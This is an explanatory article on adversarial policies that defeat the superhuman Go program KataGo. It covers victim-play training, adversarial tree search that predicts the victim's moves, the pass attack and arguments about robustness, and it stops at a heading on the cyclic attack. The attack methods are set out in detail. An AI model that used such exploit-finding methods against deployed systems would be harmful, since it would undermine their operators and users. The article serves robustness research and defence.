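# Adversarial policies against superhuman game-playing and scientific AI models

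## What it means to exploit a superhuman system

The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human champion, yet it loses to another program that amateurs beat. The second program is an adversarial policy, a strategy trained to make one particular opponent fail using only legal moves. Researchers call the attacking system the adversary and its target the victim. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team built this adversary, which wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. In a month on a public Go server, it played over 2,300 games and finished with a rank of around 17 kyu, which is novice level.

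A player can beat the champion at a game without being better than the champion. The result looks odd because people tend to treat skill at a game as a single quantity. The explanation requires some knowledge of Go, a rough idea of how the programs choose their moves, and a definition of what it means to exploit a player.

### The rules of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. John Tromp and Bill Taylor reduce the game to ten short rules in *The game of Go*, and variants of these Tromp-Taylor rules are common in computer Go.

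In Go, stones of one colour that are connected along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last one, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A player who loses a large group usually loses the game.

A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent cannot fill both at once, and a stone placed in one of them has no liberties. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can normally capture it by filling the liberties outside it first and the eye last. Players call such a group dead even while its stones are on the board. The best-known attack on KataGo targets its judgement of whether a group is alive or dead. In the short account on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a small group,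 the victim surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. The victim does not respond to the danger to its ring until it is too late.

A player may also pass instead of placing a stone, and two consecutive passes end the game. The superko rule bans any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, so players cannot capture and recapture forever.

Each player then scores a point for every stone of their colour on the board and for every empty point that connects only to stones of that colour. White usually gets a few extra points, called komi, for moving second. After both have passed, human players agree which stones are dead, meaning they could not have survived, and remove them. Tromp and Taylor permit this as a practical shortcut, but their core rules count the board as it stands, and so does a computer. Suppose Black has walled off a large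 corner that contains one dead white stone. Two humans would give Black the corner. Under the literal rules, the empty points there connect to both colours, so neither player scores them unless Black captures the stone before passing.

Wang and colleagues used a slightly more lenient version, which first removes enemy stones trapped inside "pass-alive" groups. KataGo's rules document defines these as groups that the opponent could not capture even by moving repeatedly without reply. KataGo had trained on this version at least as often as on any other set of rules, which matters because a loss under unfamiliar rules would prove little.

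### How the program chooses a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. KataGo is built around a neural network that takes a position and produces two main outputs. The policy head gives each possible next move a probability, and the value head estimates the chance of winning.

The program could simply play whatever the policy head rates highest. Normally it searches first, by a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts from the current board and walks down the tree. Where the program itself is to move, the walk follows the move with the highest value of

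V + α · P · √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here V is the average estimated value of the positions already examined beyond the candidate move, and P is the move's probability from the policy head. N is the number of positions examined so far from the walk's current position, n is the number examined beyond the candidate move, and α is a constant. The V term favours moves that have turned out well, while the rest of the formula favours moves with a high P that the search has hardly examined yet. Where the opponent is to move, the walk applies the same rule from the opponent's side. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. The number of positions examined before each move is called the number of visits, and it measures how much a program searches. When the search ends, the program picks a move with a probability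 that rises with that move's share of the visits.

Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but it can also inherit them. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) describe an example from a version of AlphaZero they had trained. Late in some games, its network rated the result of passing as a certain win but gave passing a very low probability, so the search rarely explored the move. In one instance, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but by then the move had so many visits that the program passed anyway.

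KataGo still plays much better with more visits. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of the KataGo network they attacked on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning roughly ten games in eleven. Without any search, the network's rating was about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 visits a move it reached about 3,063, which would put it among the top 500 players in the world, and with 512 visits it reached about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. These estimates come from chaining together results between several programs, not from matches against people, and they are valid only if beating a strong player reliably means being stronger. The adversary is an exception to that assumption, but no one doubts that KataGo with a few hundred visits is far beyond human players in ordinary games.

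The program trains by self-play, learning from games against copies of itself. After each batch of games, the policy head learns to imitate the moves the search ranked highest, and the value head learns to predict who won. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. The network in the main experiments was trained on about 57 million self-play games.

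### Best responses and exploitability

An Elo rating describes a system's average-case performance against the opponents it ordinarily meets. Worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent most effective against it. Game theory has long had a precise measure of the worst case.

A best response to a strategy is whatever does as well as possible against that strategy, with no regard to how it would fare against anyone else. Call the strategy π and its best response b(π). Let v* be the value of the game, meaning the average result that a player can guarantee with perfect play, and let v(π, b(π)) be what π earns when it meets its best response. Then

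exploitability of π = v* − v(π, b(π))

Where the two seats differ, as they do in Go, Timbers and colleagues work out this gap for each seat and take the average.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how exploitability is measured. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so two perfect players would each average 0. Suppose someone plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a game. Always playing rock would average 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors would average −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and the strategy's exploitability is 0.25. A player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. Two such players are in a Nash equilibrium, which means neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

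Always playing paper earns its 0.25 only because it fits one opponent's habit, and anyone who notices can win every game with scissors. Timbers and colleagues point out that the safe strategy, choosing each move at random with equal probability, only breaks even against somebody who always plays rock. Being hard to exploit and being good at exploiting others are separate abilities, and an adversary needs only the ability to exploit a single victim.

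Nobody can do this calculation for Go, which has roughly 10^170 decision points. An exact best response requires a pass through the entire tree of possible games. A computer can do that in 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, a toy version of poker, but it is barely feasible for one form of full poker, which has about 10^14 decision points.

Training an attacker gives a lower bound on a victim's exploitability. Once the victim's strategy is fixed, the victim is part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) can look for a way to beat it. A true best response would do at least as well as the trained attacker, so the attacker's result is a lower bound. In Go, a half-point in the komi rules out ties, so one colour always wins under perfect play, and two perfect players who take each colour equally often each win half their games. If an adversary also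 takes each colour equally often and wins a fraction w of its games, the victim's exploitability is at least w − ½.

Timbers and colleagues checked how close such a bound comes to the true value by testing their learned attacker on two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where the exact answer is available. It recovered between 86% and nearly 100% of the true value. The results in large games were less clear. Against their chess program, the attacker succeeded on a version from early in training but found nothing against later versions. They attributed this to a lack of signal, since an attacker that never wins has nothing to learn from. So although a successful attack proves a weakness, a failed one is little evidence of safety, because the attacker may only have got stuck.

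Their Go attacker succeeded however much their AlphaZero searched, although more search made the exploit slower to find. But the attacker won because the scoring counted dead stones as if they were alive, in positions that human players would have counted as wins for AlphaZero.

The same researchers acknowledge another drawback of exploitability. A superb chess program with one fatal line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, because a best response beats each of them every time. They differ in how hard the exploit is to find, so later work also reports the effort required. Wang and colleagues give the adversary's win rate together with the computing power it used in training and in play. This also rules out the degenerate attack of training KataGo for longer than the victim and calling the result an adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs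 Be Adversarially Robust?*, go further and ask for a program that makes no losing blunder a human would avoid, that takes a lot of computing power to train an adversary against, and that can overcome its weak spots by searching more.

On this view, KataGo's weaknesses are unsurprising, because perfect play in Go is out of reach and every real program must therefore lose to some strategy. The open question was whether anyone could find such a strategy with limited resources.

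### Non-transitivity and the hope placed in self-play

KataGo beats a human amateur and loses to its adversary, but the amateur beats the adversary. Game theorists call this pattern non-transitivity. As in rock-paper-scissors, the three players form a cycle, so they can't be ranked from strongest to weakest. Wang and colleagues treat this cycle as the distinguishing sign of a real exploit, because an adversary that was simply better at Go would have beaten the amateur too.

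There were good reasons to expect a program like KataGo to be free of such cycles. In self-play, a program meets an opponent with its own habits. If it plays the equivalent of rock too often, its copy learns to answer with paper, and the habit stops working. In idealised versions of the process, each side repeatedly works out a best response to the mixture of everything the other has played so far. Mathematicians have proved that, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such procedures converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side's strategy can be exploited. Practical self-play is less reliable, and its simplest forms can cycle without converging on games like rock-paper-scissors. Even so, the obvious exploits should come up early in training and disappear.

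Go also looked like a favourable case for robustness. Tseng and colleagues give three reasons: the programs are far beyond human level, an attacker has a limited set of legal moves each turn, and the game is adversarial by nature, so playing well should not conflict with resisting attack. Go also has no hidden information. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) note that AlphaZero-style search excels in games of this kind but cannot minimise exploitability in poker, where the cards are hidden.

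Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that in the games people enjoy, cycles are rare among the worst strategies, extremely common among middling ones, and rare again near the top. A plot of such a game, with skill as the vertical axis and the amount of cycling as the width, looks like a spinning top.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that some games contain very long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next. The proof treats moves as messages. If each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves before the result is settled, then one can write 2^n strategies that identify themselves through their moves and then win or lose according to any chosen table, including one that forms a single long cycle. In Go, the players can use half the board for signalling, which gives at least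 1,000 bits and hence a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. These strategies are artificial and play weakly. The claim that bears on KataGo, that such cycles shrink as play gets stronger, is a hypothesis based on experiments.

The experiments support it, but only for the strategies they sampled. Czarnecki and colleagues found the shape in nine games. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, analysed more than 10,000 games from a public online platform and again found the strongest cycling at middling ratings. According to *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), Czarnecki's team generated its board-game strategies by running standard search algorithms at different depths. Both samples consist of players trying to play well, rather than to beat one particular opponent even if that meant losing to everyone else, so they could easily miss a strategy like KataGo's adversary.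 Czarnecki and colleagues warned that a learning algorithm trained to beat a given set of opponents may find a very weak strategy that beats them, and that cycles may be a bigger problem for algorithms than for people.

### Policies, inputs and access

Adversarial policies are related to adversarial inputs, which are older and better known. An adversarial input is altered slightly, usually by computation, so that a model gives a wrong output. The classic example is a photograph changed imperceptibly so that an image classifier mislabels it. An adversary in a game takes its turn like any other player, without editing the victim's input, and the victim's own replies help produce the position that defeats it.

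Researchers have tried both on KataGo. Lan and colleagues added two chosen stones to a board. The stones barely changed KataGo's evaluation of who was winning at 800 visits, but they made it play badly at fewer than 50. Wang and colleagues object that the altered board could not come up in a real game. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and the altered record implied that KataGo had chosen a poor move on its previous turn. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would do better to make it resign. The objection is fair for Go, but it has less force where an attacker can tamper with the data a model receives.

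The two kinds of attack overlap, since a network that misjudges a position has received an input it handles badly. Timbers and colleagues compare their Go exploit to a patch of visual noise that a classifier labels as a dog, rather than to a picture of a dog that it labels as a car. Their attacker used legal moves to steer the game to a kind of board that the network had probably encountered only at the very start of its training.

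Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and calculate which change would do the most harm. With gray-box access, the attacker can run the model on any input and read its output, but cannot look inside it. With black-box access, the attacker can see only the system's normal behaviour, which in Go means the moves it plays.

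Most of the Go work assumes gray-box access to a victim that no longer learns. Anyone who can run a Go program at home, commercial or free, has this kind of access. KataGo's weights are public, but Wang and colleagues did not let their adversary use them and started it from a random network instead. They also wanted an attacker that searched for mistakes, and one that began as a copy of KataGo might have just become a stronger Go player. They tested the adversary on other Go programs, which it had never trained against. Success against such programs is called transfer, and they count it as an extreme case of a black-box attack.

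## Three views of what the exploits show

People who have studied the games between KataGo and its adversary mostly agree about what happened on the board, but they disagree about what it means for AI systems that do something other than play Go. Most of the argument falls under three views. The robustness-gap view is that the games show a system can become extremely capable without becoming hard to break. The special-case view is that they reveal a defect in one way of training Go programs, which researchers found under favorable conditions that few real attackers have. The attacker-resources view is that every system has weaknesses like this, and what matters is how many resources an attacker needs to find one.

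These views don't divide researchers neatly into camps. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI and co-wrote both of the main papers on attacking KataGo, argues for the robustness-gap view but has also supplied much of the case for the cost view.

### Capability does not bring robustness

The researchers who built the attacks, at FAR.AI, MIT and Berkeley, are the main proponents of the robustness-gap view. They were arguing against an assumption that, according to FAR.AI's research agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), was often made by people who work on AI safety: that systems would stop being vulnerable to attack as they grew more capable. On that assumption, image classifiers make bizarre mistakes on slightly altered pictures perhaps only because they don't yet see as well as people do, and a system that had learned to represent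 the world as well as a human might be no easier to fool than a human. Testing this requires a system that is already past human level, and the team picked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

Their argument runs as follows:

1. If great capability made a system robust by itself, it would do so in Go, where the rules and the training both favour the defender.
2. KataGo is far beyond human level, yet an attacker with a fraction of its training compute can lead it into blunders that amateurs would avoid.
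3. So great capability does not make a system robust by itself.
4. Most other AI systems lack the advantages that Go gives to a defender.
5. So other systems, including very capable ones, probably have similar holes unless their developers make a separate effort to close them.

One counterexample is enough to establish step 3, so anyone who accepts the first two premises is more or less committed to it. Step 5 is a prediction that depends on premise 4.

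Several reasons support premise 4. KataGo can check its network's initial evaluation by searching ahead, and with unlimited time this search would find perfect play. Many other systems act on their network's first output. A Go player also has at most 361 points to choose from, while a user can send a chatbot any text. In *Beyond the Board*, a summary of their later work on defences, the FAR.AI researchers infer from the difficulty of protecting a Go program that systems in messier settings will be even harder to protect.

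Outside games, robustness may also conflict with ordinary performance. The FAR.AI agenda gives the example of DensePure, a defence for image classifiers with a mathematical guarantee against small changes to a picture. It was the best defence of its kind in 2022, but it classified only 84% of unaltered images correctly, a level that unprotected classifiers had reached four years earlier. The agenda calls this loss of accuracy the "robustness tax". If the developers of the most capable systems don't accept this loss, those systems may be among the easier ones to attack.

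The agenda also claims more broadly that, as of 2023, no machine-learning system that did anything non-trivial was known to have withstood a well-resourced attack. It says attackers had broken some defences and nobody had yet made a concerted effort to break the rest.

The agenda accepts that greater capability often improves robustness, noting that image classifiers pre-trained on more data are harder to fool. The concern is that robustness may improve more slowly than capability as systems grow, which would widen the gap between them. The gap would stay the same if both improved at the same rate, and would eventually close if robustness improved faster. A single attack on a single program can't show which of these is happening.

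*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, posted in February 2023 by a writer using the name Taran on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, explains that KataGo had learned something close to the concept of a safe group, but not the concept itself. This approximation worked in ordinary games and failed when an opponent looked for positions where it differed from the real concept. Taran had been "utterly certain" that the strong programs had properly learned Go's few concepts. If such approximations are common, excellent results in normal use are weak evidence that a system has learned what its users think it has.

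Taran left open how serious the problem was. KataGo might have one or two bugs that further training would fix, or it might always have another exploit, no matter how many its developers fixed. The special-case view is roughly that the first possibility is more likely.

### A defect of one recipe, found under generous conditions

Nobody seems to have published a full case for the special-case view. It appears in pieces, in objections that readers raised on LessWrong and in concessions by the attackers themselves. Put together, they make this argument:

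1. KataGo misjudges large rings of stones because such rings hardly ever came up in the games it learned from.
2. Every program known to share the flaw learned in much the same way, through self-play in the style of AlphaZero.
3. To find the flaw, the attackers used a great deal of computing power and a copy of KataGo that they could query without limit and that never learned from its defeats.
4. Most AI systems learn in other ways, and most attackers have neither that access nor that budget.
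5. So the exploits reveal little about how easily an attacker could defeat other AI systems in practice.

David Wu, who created KataGo, endorses something like the first premise. In the comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he attributed the flaw to scarce examples combined with the network's convolutional design, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had also suspected convolutions, but conceded in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that this looked wrong after the FAR.AI team attacked a program built without them.

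The remaining version of this view blames self-play, and the attackers partly support it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents that match its own strength and way of reasoning may rarely explore unusual positions. Tony Wang, replying on LessWrong for the attack team, reported that some specialists in multi-agent learning consider it textbook material that simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable players. If they are right, the result was predictable, and better training methods may already exist. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

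The third premise comes from an exchange about Taran's wording. Taran had originally described Go as "unsolved", on the grounds that a strong amateur could now beat the best programs. One commenter, who admired the research and had commented on the paper itself, called this misleading. A person had carried out the winning strategy, but a training process much like KataGo's had discovered it, using roughly 7–14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. The commenter then imagined someone querying a perfect simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a weakness. If that person then won a match against Carlsen, the commenter said, it would be debatable whether they had really beaten him. Taran answered that players have always prepared for particular opponents, and that the score doesn't depend on where a player's knowledge came from.

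The same commenter had suggested that the problem might be specific to KataGo, but withdrew the suggestion after Wang pointed to other programs with the same weakness. The argument above is therefore about one recipe rather than one program.

The two halves of the special-case view are in tension. The first two premises treat KataGo's flaw as unusual, but the Carlsen example suggests that almost any player might lose to an attacker who could practice against a perfect copy. If so, the vulnerability is general and only the opportunity to exploit it is rare. Someone can still hold both halves, because either one weakens the inference from KataGo to practical danger elsewhere. But a developer worried about self-play should change the training, while one worried about perfect copies should prevent attackers from obtaining the system.

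### Security is a matter of cost

Most major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would let a stranger take control of a computer from a distance. People use them anyway, because finding such a flaw is beyond most attackers. The FAR.AI agenda makes this comparison to show how far machine learning lags behind ordinary software, but it also suggests a more attainable goal than perfection. The cost view applies it to Go:

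1. Every real Go program loses to some strategy, and no amount of work will make one unbeatable.
2. Attackers have limited means, and most will not pay more for an attack than they expect to gain from it.
3. Defenders can keep raising the cost of finding a new attack, at a price they can afford themselves.
4. So a defence succeeds once the next working attack costs more than attackers can or will pay, even though such an attack still exists.

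The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and the best-known statements in its favour come from the researchers who developed the attacks. After KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions, Wang and colleagues found that each gain in their adversary's win rate took more computing power than before. They thought it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, KataGo could become "computationally infeasible to exploit". Tseng and colleagues note that defending against a known attack takes few resources compared with finding it. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, and that faster ways of generating attacks would help build the collection.

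Gleave develops the economic side in *Exploitable by Default*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. An undisclosed flaw in iPhone or Android software sells for about $1 million. Plenty of people could afford one, but few buy, because it is hard to make money from a break-in. Robbing a bank is also easy in a sense, since tellers are instructed to hand over the cash, but branches keep little of it and the police usually respond. Gleave imagines similar protection for AI, with one filter on a model's inputs, another on its outputs, and people watching for abuse. An attacker might get past any one of these but would struggle to get past them all.

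Cryptography also offers a precedent for defenders pulling ahead after a long run of failures. According to the agenda, codebreakers kept pace with code designers for much of the twentieth century. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but its successor, which the US government adopted in 2001, had survived two decades of scrutiny when the agenda appeared. So a history of broken defences does not prove that the next one will break. The agenda also sets a modest standard for success, counting robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit an AI system to cause a catastrophe, even if some people could still trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade.

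Wu's experience with KataGo partly supports the cost view and partly counts against it. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he reports that adding examples by hand has corrected the vast majority of positions that KataGo used to misjudge, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings differ in size, liberties, the eyes they contain and the groups they are fighting, and there are far more combinations than any set of examples could cover. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, he adds that a given adversary probably finds one or two of these flaws, more or less arbitrarily, and exploits them without searching for the rest.

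That is a problem for premise 3. Fixing a flaw makes attacks harder only if the next flaw takes more effort to find. If hundreds of others are just as easy to find, the defender has to keep fixing flaws while attacks get barely any harder. Somebody also needs to find an exploit only once. After that, a person can learn it from game records and use it without a computer, so the effort of finding it protects the system only until the exploit becomes known.

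Gleave himself doubts that the argument carries over well to general-purpose systems. He told The Cognitive Revolution that, even if developers can just about make attacks on a Go program impractical, this is little consolation for systems that accept a far wider range of inputs. He can therefore use the cost view's reasoning and still hold the robustness-gap view, which describes what happens if developers only pursue capability, while the cost view describes what they could achieve with a dedicated effort. The two views disagree about how much effort that would take. A pessimist can also point out, as the agenda does, that progress in machine learning tends to help attackers as well as defenders, in which case the balance between them may never shift.

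### Where the views part

The table lists the questions on which the views differ, in the order the following sections cover them. Proponents have not stated a prediction on every question, so some entries are inferences from their premises.

A successful attack on a chess program would provide only limited evidence about the origin of the flaw. According to the FAR.AI agenda, which proposes attacking Leela Chess Zero, a success would be strong evidence that adversarial policies are widespread. But Leela Chess Zero is a replica of AlphaZero, so a success would show that the flaw extends beyond Go without showing that it extends beyond self-play. Most attacks on scientific models use adversarial inputs, not trained opponents. They can test whether accuracy protects a model from attack, but they can't show that KataGo's particular weakness exists elsewhere.

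| Question | Robustness-gap view | Special-case view | Cost view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the weakness real? | Yes. The adversary wins under fair rules, against deep search, and cheaply. | Yes, but it is narrow, and finding it took unusual resources. | Yes, as in every real program. The effort matters more than the win rate. |
| Where does it come from? | From something common to learned systems, so it survives changes of design and training method. | From self-play in Go, so programs that learn differently should escape it. | The origin matters only if it affects the price of a repair. |
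| Can defenders repair it? | They can stop known attacks, but new ones keep getting through at modest cost. | Yes, by correcting the training recipe. | Never completely, but each round of defence makes the next attack dearer. |
| How much access does an attacker need? | Often little, because attacks carry over between similar systems. | Unlimited use of an exact copy that does not learn. | Less access makes an attack more expensive, but not impossible. |
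| Do scientific models share it? | Yes. Accurate forecasts give no protection against an attacker. | Not this flaw. Any weakness they have needs its own explanation. | Probably, but it matters only where an attack is affordable and worth making. |
| What follows for advanced AI? | Developers should expect holes, and should not rely on capability to close them. | Little, until someone attacks those systems under realistic conditions. | Developers should budget for layered defences and track what an attack costs. |

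## How an attacker is trained, and what it did to KataGo

All three views depend on the assumption that KataGo's losses reveal a real weakness. But the adversary might simply be the better Go player, or it might be winning on a scoring technicality. Ruling out these explanations requires a close look at how the researchers trained the adversary and what happened in its games.

### From simulated robots to Go

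Early attacks on reinforcement-learning systems mostly tampered with the system's input, for instance by adding faint noise to its images. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argued that real attackers can rarely do this. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't change individual pixels in its camera image. They therefore gave their attacker a body in the victim's simulated world and limited it to actions any player there could take.

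The victims were programs that controlled humanoid robots in a physics simulator. Another team had trained them by self-play, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, to compete at sumo wrestling, penalty kicks and a game called You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim, so that it no longer learned, and trained an adversary against it. Freezing the victim turns a game for two players into a problem for one:

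next state ~ T(s, a, b), with b ~ π_v(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the adversary's action, and b is the victim's action, sampled from its fixed strategy π_v. T is the simulator's physics. Training doesn't require access to the internals of π_v. The adversary acts, observes the result and receives a reward at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train its victim.

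In You Shall Not Pass, the trained blocker collapses into a contorted position on the ground without ever standing up. It wins 86% of its games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker, which stays on its feet and gets in the way.

To find out why this worked, the team hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting value. This made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, to whom it lost 78% of its games, but it won 99% against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, since it barely obstructed the runner physically.

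Odd behaviour alone was not enough. Opponents that moved at random or went limp won less than 1% of their games at sumo and You Shall Not Pass, although they did better as goalkeepers. A sumo wrestler who falls over loses, which limited what the adversary could do. It learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Kneeling worked less well than ordinary wrestling against two other victims.

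The robots provide only limited evidence about strong systems. They were well below human skill, and Wang and colleagues point out that an adversary in such a setting can often win by causing small changes in the victim's movements. A Go program chooses among separate moves and has no body to keep balanced.

Timbers and colleagues brought the approach to Go by giving the attacker a tree search that used the victim's policy head to predict the victim's replies. They attacked two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how their value heads learned, both with 800 visits a move. The attacker won roughly 40% of its games against one and 20% against the other. The version that lost more often to the attacker was the better Go player, winning about 77% of the games between the two. A single pair of programs can't establish a rule, but in this case choosing the program that won more of those games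 would have meant choosing the more vulnerable one.

The attacker did much better when it trained against the victim in stages, with the victim's visits rising from 1 to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Wang and colleagues read the published results as a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. This AlphaZero had never played a human, so it remained unclear whether an attacker could make a clearly superhuman program blunder.

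### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues kept most of KataGo's own training program but replaced self-play with victim-play. In self-play, a program plays against itself, so it can learn from both sides' moves. In victim-play, the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns. If it also learned from KataGo's turns, it would learn to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's network started with random weights. It had 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and needed about a fiftieth as much computation to evaluate a position.

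A random network loses nearly every game to a strong Go program, so it has little to learn from. KataGo's training program partly solves this by training the network to predict more than the winner, including which player will own each point of the board at the end. The network can learn to predict ownership from lost games as well as won ones.

The rest of the solution was a curriculum, in which the adversary started against a weak version of KataGo and faced stronger ones as it improved. This was possible because KataGo's developers have released its networks from every stage of training, known as checkpoints. The first attack used six checkpoints, all without search, starting with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. The adversary moved to the next checkpoint whenever it won more than half its games.

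Training for the second attack took 28 stages. The adversary first played eleven checkpoints that did not use search, starting with a tiny early network. It then played the strongest network with search, which doubled at each stage from 2 visits per move to 131,072. In these later stages, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

### Searching against a player who makes mistakes

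The adversary also searches, normally with 600 visits a move, but it uses a modified version of KataGo's method. Ordinary tree search uses the program's own network to suggest the opponent's replies and assumes that the opponent will settle on the reply that is worst for the program. This is reasonable in self-play, where the opponent has the same network and also plays to win. An adversary that searched this way would predict that KataGo plays like the adversary, and it would reject the moves it most needs, which work only because KataGo answers them badly.

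Suppose a trap wins if KataGo answers at point A and fails if it answers at point B, and KataGo's policy head gives A a probability of 95%. Ordinary search finds that B refutes the trap and, with enough visits, values the trap at close to zero. A search that uses the policy head's probabilities to predict KataGo's answer values the trap at about 0.95.

Wang and colleagues call their corrected method adversarial MCTS, after Monte Carlo tree search. On the adversary's turns, the search chooses moves with the same formula as KataGo, except that the averages and counts include only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move. On the victim's turns, the search no longer looks for the most damaging reply. In the sampling version, it gives the position to the victim's network and draws a reply at random from the policy head's probabilities. This step is why the attack needs gray-box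 access.

Sampling predicts KataGo's moves almost exactly when KataGo plays without search. With search, KataGo plays better than its policy head alone, so sampling underestimates its strength. The recursive version fixes this by running the victim's full search every time the victim is to move in the adversary's tree. This multiplies the computation required. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move could take nearly 2.5 million network evaluations.

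The team therefore trained both adversaries with the sampling version and used the recursive one for tests. In the training games, the victim searched as much as its stage of the curriculum required, but the adversary predicted the victim's moves without accounting for that search.

### The pass attack

The first adversary trained this way wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. It takes one corner of the board, lets KataGo surround the rest, and scatters weak stones across KataGo's area. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, acknowledges that KataGo could easily capture most of these stones and win decisively. Instead, KataGo passes, the adversary passes in reply, and the game ends. Because the adversary's stones are still there, KataGo gets no points for its unsecured territory, and the adversary wins with its corner.

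This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics chip. Wang and colleagues estimate that this was 0.13% of the computing power used to train the KataGo network.

They also examined how KataGo evaluated the final positions of 250 games. After its last move, KataGo's value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and the network predicted a win by about 134 points on average, but KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. It passed early and lost in 247 games, and won the three in which it played on. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can evaluate these positions correctly.

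Go players quickly objected. In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, commenters pointed out that KataGo had won these games under every set of rules that people use, since human players would remove the scattered stones as dead. One commenter thought the result reflected well on KataGo. In their view, its developers had built it for human players, and it behaved as those players would want, because they would find it tiresome to capture every dead stone before passing.

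One of the researchers answered that KataGo's network receives the current rules as part of its input and had trained under the rules of these games. Those rules ignore some dead stones, but only inside pass-alive areas, which the opponent can never take, and KataGo's area was not pass-alive. KataGo would not have won under any of the area-scoring rules it has ever supported. It also has optional settings that make it pass sooner for human opponents' convenience, but Wang and colleagues had turned them off.

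Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion accepted nearly all of this but still saw no fault in KataGo. The commenter argued that such positions may have been very rare in the network's training, so its initial evaluation of them is wrong, but a little search is enough to check what happens if both sides pass. The commenter compared this to driving on a road with many lifelike dummies of children and a few real children. Drivers would eventually hit a child if they were tired, but not if they were alert. Training people for that road would make them slower or less attentive to ordinary dangers.

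In tests, the attack weakened as KataGo searched more. When KataGo used 8 visits a move, the adversary won 15% of its games with the sampling search and 88% with the recursive one. At 16 visits the recursive version won 8%, and from 32 visits upward the attack failed. Hardly anyone runs KataGo with so little search. The flaw could also be found without any learning. A hand-written program that plays random moves along the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search.

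The researcher is right about the rules, so KataGo did not lose at a game it had not learned. But the commenter is right that the attack does not work against KataGo at superhuman strength. The attack shows that the network, before any search, badly misjudges a rare kind of ending.

### Taking the pass away

Wang and colleagues then removed the technicality and trained again to see whether an attack could work without it. They changed the code so that KataGo could not pass while it had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. They also stopped it from playing inside that territory, because a program that must keep moving could otherwise fill its own liberties until the territory was no longer safe.

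The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. The change weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary play. The modified program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

The ban on passing did create a new weakness. In a Go standoff called seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so neither should move there. A program that cannot pass may have to. One adversary, trained from an early KataGo network instead of a random one, learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the modified program, but it lost to the unmodified KataGo. Beating the modified program is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the original unless the same attack also works there.

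### The cyclic attack

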